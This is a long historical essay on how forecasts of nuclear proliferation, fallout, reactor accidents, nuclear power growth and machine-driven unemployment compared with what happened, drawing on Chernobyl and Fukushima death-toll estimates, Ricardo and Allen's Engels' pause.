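Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, examined how typical Kennedy's error was. He compared forecasts from 1945 to 2007, in declassified American intelligence estimates and the English-language writing of independent experts, with what happened. He left out Soviet and Chinese forecasts. He read the documents as a historian and did not score every prediction, so his survey can establish the direction of the errors better than their average size.

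Forecasters overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread. Pessimists outnumbered optimists in every period, and even the optimists in the survey expected proliferation and hoped only to slow it down. If every country that forecasters ever placed among the leading suspects had built a bomb, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers by the time Yusuf wrote. Sweden, Japan and West Germany each seemed certain to build one at some point, but none did. Every country that did build a bomb had appeared on the lists beforehand, though long lists made it easier to include them all.

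Forecasts of when countries would get the bomb were wrong in both directions. An American intelligence report circulated five days before the first Soviet test, in August 1949, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. In 1957 analysts thought China was more than ten years from a bomb, but it took seven. They had also expected a plutonium device, and China used uranium. India tested in 1974, years after the forecast dates of 1967 or 1968. Proliferation in general was therefore slower than feared, but the two countries that worried Washington most got the bomb sooner than forecast.

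Forecasts of the size of the Soviet arsenal were similarly pessimistic. A 1957 estimate held that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. In the late 1960s, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to deploy up to 7,000 anti-missile launchers, but it deployed about 100. However, American analysts underestimated the number of Soviet medium-range missiles throughout the Cold War.

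Independent experts were gloomier than the intelligence agencies, especially before 1964, when the agencies at least noted that many capable countries did not want a bomb. In 1966 the agencies correctly named only India as likely to go nuclear in the next several years. That same year Beaton, a British defence writer, published his forecast of 32 nuclear powers, which Yusuf points out was based on little but conjecture. Beaton had been optimistic four years earlier. He and John Maddox had cited India, Israel, Sweden and Canada as countries that could build a bomb but had chosen not to, and they expected that restraint to last, but two of the four later built one.

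The agencies lost their advantage after India's test. Within a year the CIA listed ten countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear weapons, but only Pakistan and South Africa did so. Yusuf finds similar surges of pessimism after China's test in 1964 and after the exposure in 2003 of a black market in nuclear technology run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. Each time, people responded to one event by raising their estimates for many other countries at once.

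### Capability and intention

Yusuf's main explanation is that forecasters assumed any country able to build a bomb would build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, expressed this assumption in 1960 when he wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was physically able to. This was already false by Beaton and Maddox's account, in which Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 but was hostile to having one.

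In 1960 the most careful public study of the period, by an American research group called the National Planning Association, used indices of technology and industry to identify twelve countries that could produce a few plutonium bombs within five years. They included Belgium, Switzerland and both Germanys. Only three of the twelve ever built nuclear weapons: China, India and France, which had tested its first that year. The list may have been quite accurate about which countries were capable, and was misleading only when readers took it for a list of future nuclear powers. Kennedy's 1960 phrase "a nuclear capacity" could mean either the ability to build nuclear weapons or the possession of them.

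Analysts have good reasons to prefer judging capability. Reactors and enrichment plants are physical things that spies and satellites can find, whereas a decision to build a bomb may exist only in a few people's heads. A political scientist's comparison of American, British and German agencies, published by Good Authority, found that Western intelligence had a remarkably good record of tracking nuclear technology during the Cold War, with the Americans best. It also observed that a country's own leaders may not know whether they want a weapon. These findings are consistent with Yusuf's survey, because the agencies were good at measuring programmes that existed but much worse at guessing which governments would start or finish one.

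Some officials treated capability and intention separately. In a 1963 memorandum, McNamara rated motivation as high for China and low or unclear for most of the other countries. Kennedy left those ratings out when he spoke to the press a month later, which made independent experts more alarmed.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The forecasters' defenders could argue that the warnings frightened governments into acting. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they got access to civil nuclear technology and a promise from the existing nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. If the treaty and related policies stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, Kennedy's forecast failed because governments acted on it.

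The political scientist Nicholas Miller has the best evidence for this. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), he writes that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving towards a bomb after China's test, and that American efforts were important in stopping all but India. He adds in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (2015) that America established a credible threat of sanctions in the 1970s, which deterred countries that depended on the United States. This would also explain why sanctions look useless once imposed, because a government that could be deterred has usually given up by then.

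Mueller replies that few countries wanted the weapons, because they are expensive and have almost no military use. He also thinks that efforts to stop proliferation have sometimes made the bomb more attractive, and that the wars and sanctions inspired by those efforts have led to far more deaths than all nuclear explosions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Israel's bomb did not set off a chain of proliferation, although Israel was surrounded by rivals.

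Rough arithmetic suggests that both sides are partly right. If Japan, Taiwan and Australia had all finished their bombs by 1975, there would have been 10 nuclear powers instead of 7. That is a large effect, but it covers only 3 of the 13 additional powers needed to reach Kennedy's upper figure of 20. The rest would have had to come mostly from Europe, where American promises of protection gave allies a reason to abstain. Those promises predated the alarm, and American analysts had said in 1960 that European allies would hold back as long as they trusted the promises.

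The treaty is also a poor excuse for forecasts made after it existed. The CIA analysts of 1975 knew about it and could have allowed for it, yet they were wrong about eight countries out of ten. Action on the alarm probably kept the number of nuclear powers lower than it would have been, but that does not make the forecasts good.

### Fallout and nuclear winter

While forecasters argued about war, nuclear weapons were harming people through tests. The bombs dropped on Japan exploded high in the air, so they produced little fallout, the radioactive dust left by a nuclear explosion. Explosions near the ground produce far more because they suck up debris. In March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb near the ground at Bikini Atoll, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers expected. Its fallout sickened people on islands downwind. It also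 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that year.

Fallout from later tests spread thinly around the world. At his press conference in March 1963, Kennedy said that every test affected generations yet to be born, but he treated fallout as an addition to the real danger, which was that more countries would get nuclear weapons. The physicist Edward Teller was less worried about fallout, and a chapter of his book *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (1962) is titled "The Fallout Scare".

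Nobody can count the deaths from fallout, because any extra cancers can't be distinguished from the far larger number with other causes. Researchers estimate them by measuring the risk at high doses and assuming that it falls in proportion to the dose. Mueller objects that this assumption has no conclusive scientific basis, and it does remain in dispute. In 1991 International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a campaigning group, used this kind of reasoning to estimate that atmospheric tests would eventually cause about 2.4 million cancer deaths. Even a tenth of that would be comparable to the death toll of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The alarm about fallout also did some measurable good by helping to bring about the 1963 treaty, after which only France and China continued testing in the atmosphere.

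People recognised a second danger much later. From the start, popular stories had imagined the end of humanity, but usually by radiation. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), the last survivors wait in Melbourne for a radioactive cloud. Officials thought mainly about the countries at war. Kennedy told Americans in July 1963 that a full nuclear exchange could kill more than 300 million Americans, Europeans and Russians in under an hour, but he gave no figure for the "untold numbers elsewhere" who would also die.

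In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from burning cities and forests could block much of the sunlight. A team that included Richard Turco and Carl Sagan modelled the effect on temperature in 1983 and called it *nuclear winter*. The sun heats the soot, which rises too high for rain to wash it out and can stay aloft for years while harvests fail. Most of the deaths would be from starvation in countries that no bomb had hit. Other modellers soon argued that the cooling would be milder, and researchers still disagree about how much soot a war would send that high.

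Nuclear winter is itself an untested forecast. Those who had studied the Hamburg firestorm knew that cities burn, but the first calculation of what the smoke might do came 37 years after Hiroshima. The alarmists of the 1950s may have been right that a large war could threaten most of humanity but wrong about how, in which case a fallout shelter stocked for two weeks would not have prepared a family for the main danger.

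### Deterrence and the position in 2026

The hypothesis that early alarms underestimated long-term change fits nuclear weapons poorly, because some people foresaw much of that change early. The American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars rather than win them. He also thought that weaker countries might get the bomb and upset their relations with great powers. A 1954 article in The Spectator recalled that British scientists had assumed after Hiroshima that both halves of the world would own large numbers of bombs within fifteen years, and both did before that time was up.

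Scholars are less sure how much deterrence changed the way states behave. According to one influential theory, once each side can strike back after any attack, neither can win a war and competition between them should fade. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) reviews three books that find otherwise. Brendan Green's book uses declassified papers from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations to explain why states keep competing under nuclear stalemate. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that stalemate is hard to reach and hard to keep. Mark Bell uses British, South African and American cases to show that countries that acquire the bomb use it to support different foreign policies. Great powers have not fought each other directly on a large scale since the Korean War, but they have never stopped preparing to. Nobody knows for certain how much of this peace is due to nuclear weapons.

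The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, learned to bargain over nuclear weapons. A Quincy Institute brief describes their main treaties, from SALT I, the first strategic arms agreement, to New START. Most of the treaties limited only one type of weapon or delivery system, but they had strong provisions for checking compliance. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

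Much of that system has since gone. New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range arsenals of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 with no successor in place. A task force report from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the arrangements for preventing proliferation as under strain, and an analysis on The Republic of Agora (2025) finds that every nuclear-armed state is increasing its capabilities. If inspections and limits helped keep the yearly risk down, judging future risk by the past 81 years would underestimate it.

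## Nuclear power, its accidents and its unmet promises

A power reactor runs on the same chain reaction as an atomic bomb, and from the 1950s people expected reactors to bring catastrophe, limitless energy or both. Reactor accidents have killed far fewer people than many feared, although two emptied whole towns. Forecasts of growth were also much too high. In the early 1970s American officials expected about 1,000 reactors in the United States by 2000, but the country had 104.

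### Images older than the bomb

In *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, the American historian Spencer Weart (2012) argues that stories of atomic doom and salvation circulated before anyone had split an atom, and he traces them to the symbols of medieval alchemy. In the standard plot, as the philosopher Robert Crease retells it in *Nuclear fear revisited*, a magician probes nature's secrets and releases a power he cannot control. Twentieth-century versions replace the magician with a scientist.

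Hopes for nuclear energy were as old as fears of it. Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, a review of Weart's book, mentions newspaper stories from around 1900 in which a little uranium could drive a steamship across the ocean. In a 1936 film, a scientist cures disease with a radium ray but also acquires a deadly touch.

Weart thinks people applied these images to weapons first and then to reactors. Fallout from bomb tests frightened people in the 1950s, and when the 1963 treaty moved most tests underground, their fear shifted to power stations. Weart told Crease that much of the fear of reactors is "displaced fear of nuclear war". He found that nuclear fear declined after 1986, when relations between the superpowers improved.

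The timing fits this theory only in part. Three-quarters of Americans in a 1956 survey supported nuclear power, although fallout was already in the news. Fear of war rose sharply in the early 1980s, but according to Scientific American, concern about reactors eased because the industry had stopped growing. The decline after 1986 is ambiguous too, because the Chernobyl accident that year also slowed reactor building.

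Gordin (2012), reviewing *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, objects that the link between bombs and reactors is more than symbolic. Reactors make plutonium for warheads, the uranium for both comes from the same mines, and the American agency that promoted reactors also made the bombs. Someone who distrusted that agency because of its weapons had a reason to distrust its reactors. In any case, a danger can be large or small however old the images of it are.

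### Dread and expected deaths

Psychologists studied the same fear by asking people to rate risks. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues published a study in which 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, assessed 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants who judged risk ranked the items by the risk of dying, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. All participants then rated each item on nine seven-point scales, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it is new and whether it kills many at once.

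The nine scales overlapped so much that two factors accounted for most of the differences. One, *dread*, combined catastrophic potential, certain death and a gut feeling of horror. The other, *unknown risk*, combined newness, delayed effects and poor understanding.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein extended the work in *Rating the Risks* (1979). The League members and a group of students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth and a group of risk experts twentieth. The experts' scores closely followed estimates of annual deaths, but lay people's did so only moderately. Ratings of dread and lethality, and people's own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years, together predicted the League members' and students' scores almost perfectly.

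Respondents' guesses about deaths in a disastrous year are the closest thing in this research to a public forecast. Almost 40 per cent expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in such a year, and over 25 per cent expected 100,000. *Rating the Risks* contrasts these guesses with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment for the American government, which estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly. The comparison is a little unfair to the public because it leaves out later cancer deaths, which the same assessment estimated at about 1,500 a year for some 30 years. Including them brings the total to nearly 50,000, so a guess of 100,000 was too high by a factor of about two, though the assessment put the odds against such an accident in any one year at about two million to one.

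Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online in 2013 with 75 Americans. The order of the perceived risks had hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings. Nuclear power ranked second, after handguns, and participants rated it the most dreaded, least controllable and least voluntary item on the list. Both samples were small, and the correlations between dread and perceived risk do not show that dread causes people to see a risk as large, since someone who already believes that reactors are deadly will also dread them.

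### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

*The China Syndrome*, a 1979 film about a reactor that comes close to meltdown, included a warning that an accident could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Less than two weeks after the film's release, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted, but the heavy containment building held. About 144,000 people left the area, most of them for a few days.

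The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the 2 million people near Three Mile Island received an average of 1 millirem from the accident, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The U.S. Department of Energy reports no injuries, deaths or direct health effects. Even if every tiny dose carries a proportionate risk, the expected toll is one or two cancer deaths. The clearest harm was short-lived mental distress.

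Chernobyl was much worse. The reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986 and released radioactive material for ten days. The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, reviewed twenty years of evidence in *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011). Two workers died in the immediate aftermath, and acute radiation sickness killed 28 of the 134 staff and emergency workers who developed it.

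Children suffered the main measured harm among the public from the Chernobyl accident. Radioactive iodine fell on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. The iodine then collected in their thyroid glands. Soviet authorities were slow to stop them drinking the milk. By 2015 doctors had registered nearly 20,000 thyroid cancers among people in the affected regions who were under 18 at the time of the accident. UNSCEAR's *Evaluation of Data on Thyroid Cancer* (2018) attributes about a quarter of such cases to radiation, with a range of at least 7 to 50 per cent. That suggests about 5,000 cases, but possibly as few as 1,400 or as many as 10,000. The disease is usually treatable, and 15 cases had proved fatal by 2005.

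Scientists who assessed the accident in 1987 had predicted most of this. They expected a considerable increase in thyroid cancer, especially among people exposed as children, but little detectable increase in other cancers. They also expected psychological trauma for millions. Within a year of the accident, they had correctly predicted the kinds of harm it would cause, and did much better than pre-war planners had done with air raids.

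Displacement was again a large part of the harm. Soviet authorities evacuated 116,000 people and later relocated another 230,000, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*. Many lost their social networks and were stigmatized as "exposed". The film was right that an accident could make land uninhabitable, though the exclusion zone was far smaller than Pennsylvania.

### Why estimates for Chernobyl differ

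Published estimates of the eventual death toll from Chernobyl range from a few thousand to tens of thousands or more. Most come from multiplying the number of people exposed by their average dose and by the risk of fatal cancer per sievert, the unit of dose.

Like the estimates for test fallout, it usually relies on the *linear no-threshold* assumption that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. If 100 millisieverts give a person a 1 per cent chance of fatal cancer, 1 millisievert gives a 0.01 per cent chance. One millisievert each to a million people would therefore cause 100 deaths, the same number as 100 millisieverts each to ten thousand people.

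This makes the total depend heavily on how many lightly exposed people the estimate includes. In 2006 Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, in *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, set their new estimate beside two earlier ones:

| Population | People | Average dose (millisieverts) | Predicted cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the strictest zones | 600,000 | 66 | 4,000 |
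| The same groups and residents of other contaminated areas | 6 million | 14 | 9,000 |
| Most of Europe | 570 million | 0.5 | 16,000 |

The best-known figure comes from the first row. WHO's press release *Chernobyl* (2005) announced that up to 4,000 people "could eventually die" and that fewer than 50 deaths had so far been directly due to radiation. The estimate of 4,000 left out millions of people who received smaller doses. The Chernobyl Forum (2005), the group of UN bodies and governments behind the announcement, noted that about 100,000 people in the most exposed groups would die of cancer unrelated to the accident.

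The assumed risk per sievert also affects the estimated death toll. The Ecologist's *It's not over yet! 40,000 more cancer deaths predicted in Chernobyl aftermath* reports a calculation that multiplies a collective dose of 400,000 person-sieverts by a 10 per cent risk. The 16,000 deaths estimated by Cardis and colleagues imply a risk of roughly 5.6 per cent, which would reduce the 40,000 to about 22,000. Gronlund (2011), in *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?*, estimates 27,000 deaths worldwide. These estimates are of the same order of magnitude once they cover similar populations.

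It is harder to determine whether the small doses do any harm. The average European received 0.5 millisieverts from Chernobyl over twenty years and about 20 from natural sources. UNSCEAR finds that the evidence does not support assuming, with reasonable certainty, that doses below 30 millisieverts over that period cause extra illness or death. If such doses were harmless, most of the 16,000 predicted deaths would not occur. Nobody can settle this by counting cases, because several hundred million other cancers are expected in Europe by 2065. UNSCEAR accepts the linear assumption as a cautious basis for safety rules but declines to use it to project deaths.

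The absence of a visible increase therefore can't show that nobody died. Baverstock and Williams also thought the official statement too reassuring, and warned in 2006 that the focus on thyroid cancer had diverted attention from other possible effects. But claims of much larger death tolls need stronger evidence than a general rise in mortality. Cardis and colleagues found that adult cancer deaths had risen in Belarus and Ukraine, but so had deaths from other causes, which makes radiation an unlikely explanation.

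### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The prime minister asked for a worst-case scenario, which involved evacuating people up to 250 kilometres away, an area that includes Tokyo. The scenario depended on further failures that did not happen.

Nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima. UNSCEAR concluded in its 2020 report that radiation had caused no documented harm to residents' health and that any future increase in cancer was unlikely to be detectable. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted, for compensation purposes, that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. Assuming that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at low doses, John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson estimated in 2012 that the accident would eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths worldwide,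 with a range of 15 to 1,300.

The evacuation did far more measurable damage. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and about 50 hospital and nursing-home patients died during the move or soon afterwards. Officials in Fukushima Prefecture have since certified more than 2,300 deaths as "disaster-related", a category that excludes deaths caused directly by the earthquake or tsunami. These include suicides and the deaths of elderly people whose health failed after repeated moves. The reactors did not cause all of these deaths, since the tsunami also destroyed homes and hospitals, but Fukushima has many more such deaths than neighbouring prefectures where the tsunami killed far more people.

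Evacuating on the first night was reasonable even if it saved nobody, because officials did not know how much radiation would escape. It was harder to justify moving frail patients without medical care, or keeping people away for years from places where doses were low. In those decisions, fear of radiation probably led to more deaths than the radiation could have caused.

Overconfidence also contributed to the accident. In 2008 engineers at the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but managers asked for more study and built no new defences. Safety experts had also been too optimistic about reactors in general. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted in the three accidents. The comparison is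 rough because the study covered only American designs, but it suggests that experts underestimated how often accidents would happen, while much of the public overestimated how many people they would kill.

### Coal in place of reactors

After Fukushima, Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months, and it closed the last three in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the harm in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power-plant records to predict how much each plant would generate under given conditions, then simulated the same hours with the closed reactors still running. The comparison showed that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and they estimated the additional air pollution and deaths caused by the extra coal.

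The 2019 draft of "The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. The version published in 2022 puts the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths. It concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of nuclear accidents to judge the closures worthwhile.

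The simulated alternative, in which the reactors stayed open, is open to question. Germany had legislated for a phase-out in 2002 and extended the reactors' lives only in 2010, so several would have closed within a few years anyway. A government that kept its reactors might also have built less wind and solar power. The deaths attributed to the closures, like most of those projected for Chernobyl, are statistical estimates, and the individual victims can't be identified. But the evidence that ordinary levels of air pollution kill people is much stronger than the evidence that very small radiation doses do, so this uncertainty doesn't justify the closures.

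In *Death Rays*, a talk to a National Academy of Sciences panel, Weart attributes about 30,000 premature deaths to reactor closures in Germany and Japan but gives no source. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato had published a similar estimate in 2019, of 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017. They compared what happened with a scenario in which both countries cut fossil fuels instead of nuclear power. That is a demanding standard for Japan, which had to check its reactors after the tsunami regardless of public opinion.

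Edson Severnini found more direct evidence in the Tennessee Valley, where safety concerns led the local utility to shut two nuclear plants in 1985. Coal plants increased their output, and average birth weight fell by about 5 per cent in the places where pollution rose most. In all these cases, acting on an alarm reduced the risk of an accident but caused a different harm that drew much less attention.

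### A thousand reactors by 2000

Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in September 1954 that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Historians disagree about whether he meant ordinary reactors or fusion, which nobody has yet turned into a power source. The chairman of the electronics company RCA expected every home to have its own atomic power plant by 1980, according to Scientific American.

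By the early 1970s officials were publishing numbers:

| Forecast | Expected in 2000 | Actual in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, for the United States | about 1,000 reactors | 104 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1974, for the world | about 4,450 gigawatts | about 350 gigawatts |
| French government plan, 1974 | about 170 reactors | 59 |

These forecasters overestimated the change over the next quarter of a century by a factor of three to thirteen, which is the opposite of what Amara's law predicts. Some opponents also overestimated how much reactors would transform the economy, but they expected people to dislike the result. An anti-nuclear book of the late 1970s warned that the industry was leading to "a robotic slave society".

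Scientific American blames fear for much of the shortfall in America. It says opponents had created enough legal obstacles and delays before Three Mile Island to make nuclear power uncompetitive, and that the accident ended its remaining prospects. Delay is expensive because most of the cost of nuclear electricity is in building the plant. A company that borrows $1 billion at 10 per cent owes about $1.6 billion after five years of construction and $2.6 billion after ten.

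But American reactor orders collapsed when the oil crisis slowed the growth of electricity use after 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident. Demand had been growing by about 7 per cent a year. At that rate it would have risen nearly sixfold by 2000, but it only doubled. Slower demand therefore accounts for a factor of about three in the tenfold error, and cost, regulation and opposition must account for the rest.

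These causes are hard to separate, because fear leads to regulation and regulation raises costs. In a 2020 study of American construction costs, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety requirements were an important reason for the increase, but not the only one. Indirect costs such as engineering and supervision accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987, and workers also became less productive. In France, by comparison, the government backed one state-owned utility and gave protesters few ways to stop it. The country got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors by 2000, but even there planners had expected nearly three times as many reactors as were built. Public fear probably made the American shortfall larger, but the forecasts would have been far too high even without it.

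Nuclear power supplied about 9 per cent of the world's electricity in the mid-2020s, down from a peak of about 17.5 per cent in 1996. China is building the most reactors. In the United States, two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

Data centres have given the industry new customers. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor had closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and its owner plans to restart it in 2027. Google, Amazon and Meta have also signed nuclear deals, some for small reactor designs that no one has yet run commercially. Most new plants could not open before the 2030s, so other sources will have to meet most of the growth in demand until then. In 2025 the International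 Atomic Energy Agency's high projection for 2050 was 992 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, less than a quarter of what the agency had once expected for 2000.

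## Machines and unemployment from the Luddites to the 1960s

Machines that replace workers do their damage over years, unlike air raids and reactor accidents. People often confuse two forecasts in alarms about these machines: that they will leave a large part of the population permanently without work, and that they will ruin the people in a particular trade. Between 1811 and the 1960s, the forecast of permanent mass unemployment was repeatedly wrong, but the forecast of ruin for a particular trade was sometimes right.

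### What the Luddites wanted

The original Luddites had narrower complaints than the general dislike of new technology that their name now suggests. The first, in 1811, were framework knitters around Nottingham, who made stockings on a hand-operated frame invented in 1589. They earned their living on the frame and did not want to abolish it. They objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired people without an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make cloth for cheap, badly sewn stockings. The frame-breakers often spared the machines of employers who paid the agreed rates. In 1812 the knitters also backed a bill to regulate the trade, but the House of Lords rejected it.

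In Yorkshire the dispute was about a machine that did replace people. Croppers trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears and were among the best-paid workers in the trade, until the shearing frame let less skilled men do the same work faster. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E.P. Thompson describes proposals to introduce the machines gradually and find other work for the displaced men, or to tax machine-dressed cloth at sixpence a yard and put the money into a fund for the unemployed. A threatening letter from 1812 demanded an end to "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality", a demand that did not extend to harmless machinery.

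Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men at York. By one count from 1817, about three-quarters of Yorkshire's roughly 3,400 croppers had no work or only part-time work. The machines and the poor trade after the Napoleonic Wars both contributed, but the croppers' fears for their own occupation had proved accurate within a few years.

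### Ricardo's concession

Many economists thought that machinery benefited every class. David Ricardo, the most influential of them, withdrew his support for this view in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He had assumed that an employer who needed fewer workers in one trade would use his capital to employ the same number in another. He now thought that machinery could shrink the fund that paid wages, and that workers' fear of it was not based on "prejudice and error".

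Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist sets half of them to build a machine, so he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth only £7,500. He is no poorer, because he still has his £20,000 of capital and his £2,000 profit. But after he has consumed the profit, he has only £5,500 in goods to pay the next year's wages. Ricardo did not count the workers, but at £26 a year each, or ten shillings a week, the example works out like this:

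| | Before | While building the machine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Workers employed | 500 | 500 | about 210 |

More than half the workers lose their jobs, and the employer has no reason to mind, since his profit is the same.

Ricardo put limits on this conclusion. He had assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but said that in practice employers adopt machines gradually and buy them mostly with new savings. Cheaper goods would also help capitalists to save more, and he expected those savings to restore the demand for labour "soon", though he did not say how long workers would have to wait. He conceded that machines could throw people out of work, but not that the unemployment would last. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because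 capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain.

Later economists have criticized the example many times (Freni and Salvadori, 2019, *Ricardo on machinery*). The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell objected that displaced workers would accept lower pay until employers found it worthwhile to hire them again. If he was right, machines of this kind lower wages rather than employment, so anyone who looks only for unemployment will miss the harm.

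Economists today often link Ricardo's change of mind to the textile industry. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, call that influence likely, while a research summary from the MIT Stone Center (2026) states more firmly that he had seen weavers' wages collapse firsthand. His chapter doesn't settle the matter, because it mentions clothiers and cotton manufacturers only as other trades to which the argument would apply and doesn't mention handloom weavers.

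Nobody at the time could check the theory properly. In 1832 the mathematician Charles Babbage wrote in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* that the answer depended on facts which "unfortunately, have not yet been collected".

### Engels' pause

Economic historians have since collected many of those facts. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares output per worker in Britain with the average real wage, meaning what a worker's pay could buy:

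| | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

If wages had kept pace with output, the average worker in 1840 would have earned about 30 per cent more. The worst period was 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by about a fifth and the real wage did not grow at all. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, at about the time it was ending. Engels' collaborator Karl Marx expected the misery to deepen, but the longest rise in wages yet seen followed.

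Allen explains both phases with one model. Inventions after 1800 made capital more valuable, and because machines and labour were poor substitutes for each other in the economy as a whole, a larger share of income went to profits. That share rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists invested part of the extra profit. By mid-century they had built enough factories, railways and housing for the growing workforce, and wages began to rise with productivity. Ricardo had expected roughly this recovery, but it took about forty years.

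In Allen's simulations, the pause in wage growth occurs only when technical progress speeds up and the population grows. Without population growth, wages roughly keep up with output. His account is plausible, but he fitted the model to estimates of national output for only a handful of years, so its close match with history is weaker evidence than it looks. Other historians put more weight on bad harvests, the wars with France and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846.

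Gregory Clark also disputes the figures themselves, arguing that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's sources suggest, which would make workers the main winners of the industrial revolution. Allen replies that an index combining the best price data from both sides is much closer to his own, and that even Clark's wage series contains a pause. He also thinks Clark overestimated property income in 1801 by using rents on new lettings, which were higher than average rents during wartime inflation. These are good arguments that there was a pause, though Allen accepts that Clark's figures would make it milder.

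Nicholas Crafts raises a different objection in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*. He finds that workers' share of national income changed little, and that their pay lagged mainly when measured against the prices of what they bought rather than what they produced. On that reading, expensive food and housing held back living standards more than machinery did. There is therefore better evidence that average living standards stalled for a long time than that machines were the cause. People had also feared mass unemployment, which is a different harm from stalled wages.

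### The handloom weavers

The alarm was most accurate for the cotton handloom weavers, although machines helped them at first. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, which increased demand for weavers to turn it into cloth. Then factory owners adopted the power loom, and the number in Britain rose from about 2,400 in 1813 to about 100,000 twenty years later. A handloom weaver who earned more than 20 shillings a week in 1805 would have earned about 6 in the early 1830s. Prices also fell, but by much less.

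The power loom was only one cause of the handloom weavers' decline. By 1820 their earnings had already fallen by more than half, although there were only about 14,000 power looms and some 240,000 handloom weavers. The work was easy to learn, so discharged soldiers, Irish migrants and others short of work crowded into the trade and drove down the price of cloth. The power loom then removed any chance of recovery. People who blamed the machine were right about who would suffer and how badly, but only partly right about why.

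Weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage in 1808 and several times afterwards, without success. An official inquiry around 1840 advised them to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. That was sensible for the children, but a weaver of fifty had few other ways to earn a living. Many weavers stayed at their looms for the rest of their lives.

Figures for the whole cotton industry give almost no hint of this. The statistician George Henry Wood estimated the number of workers as follows:

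| | Factory workers | Handloom weavers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 126,000 | 240,000 | 366,000 |
| 1830 | 185,000 | 240,000 | 425,000 |
| 1840 | 262,000 | 123,000 | 385,000 |
| 1850 | 331,000 | 43,000 | 374,000 |

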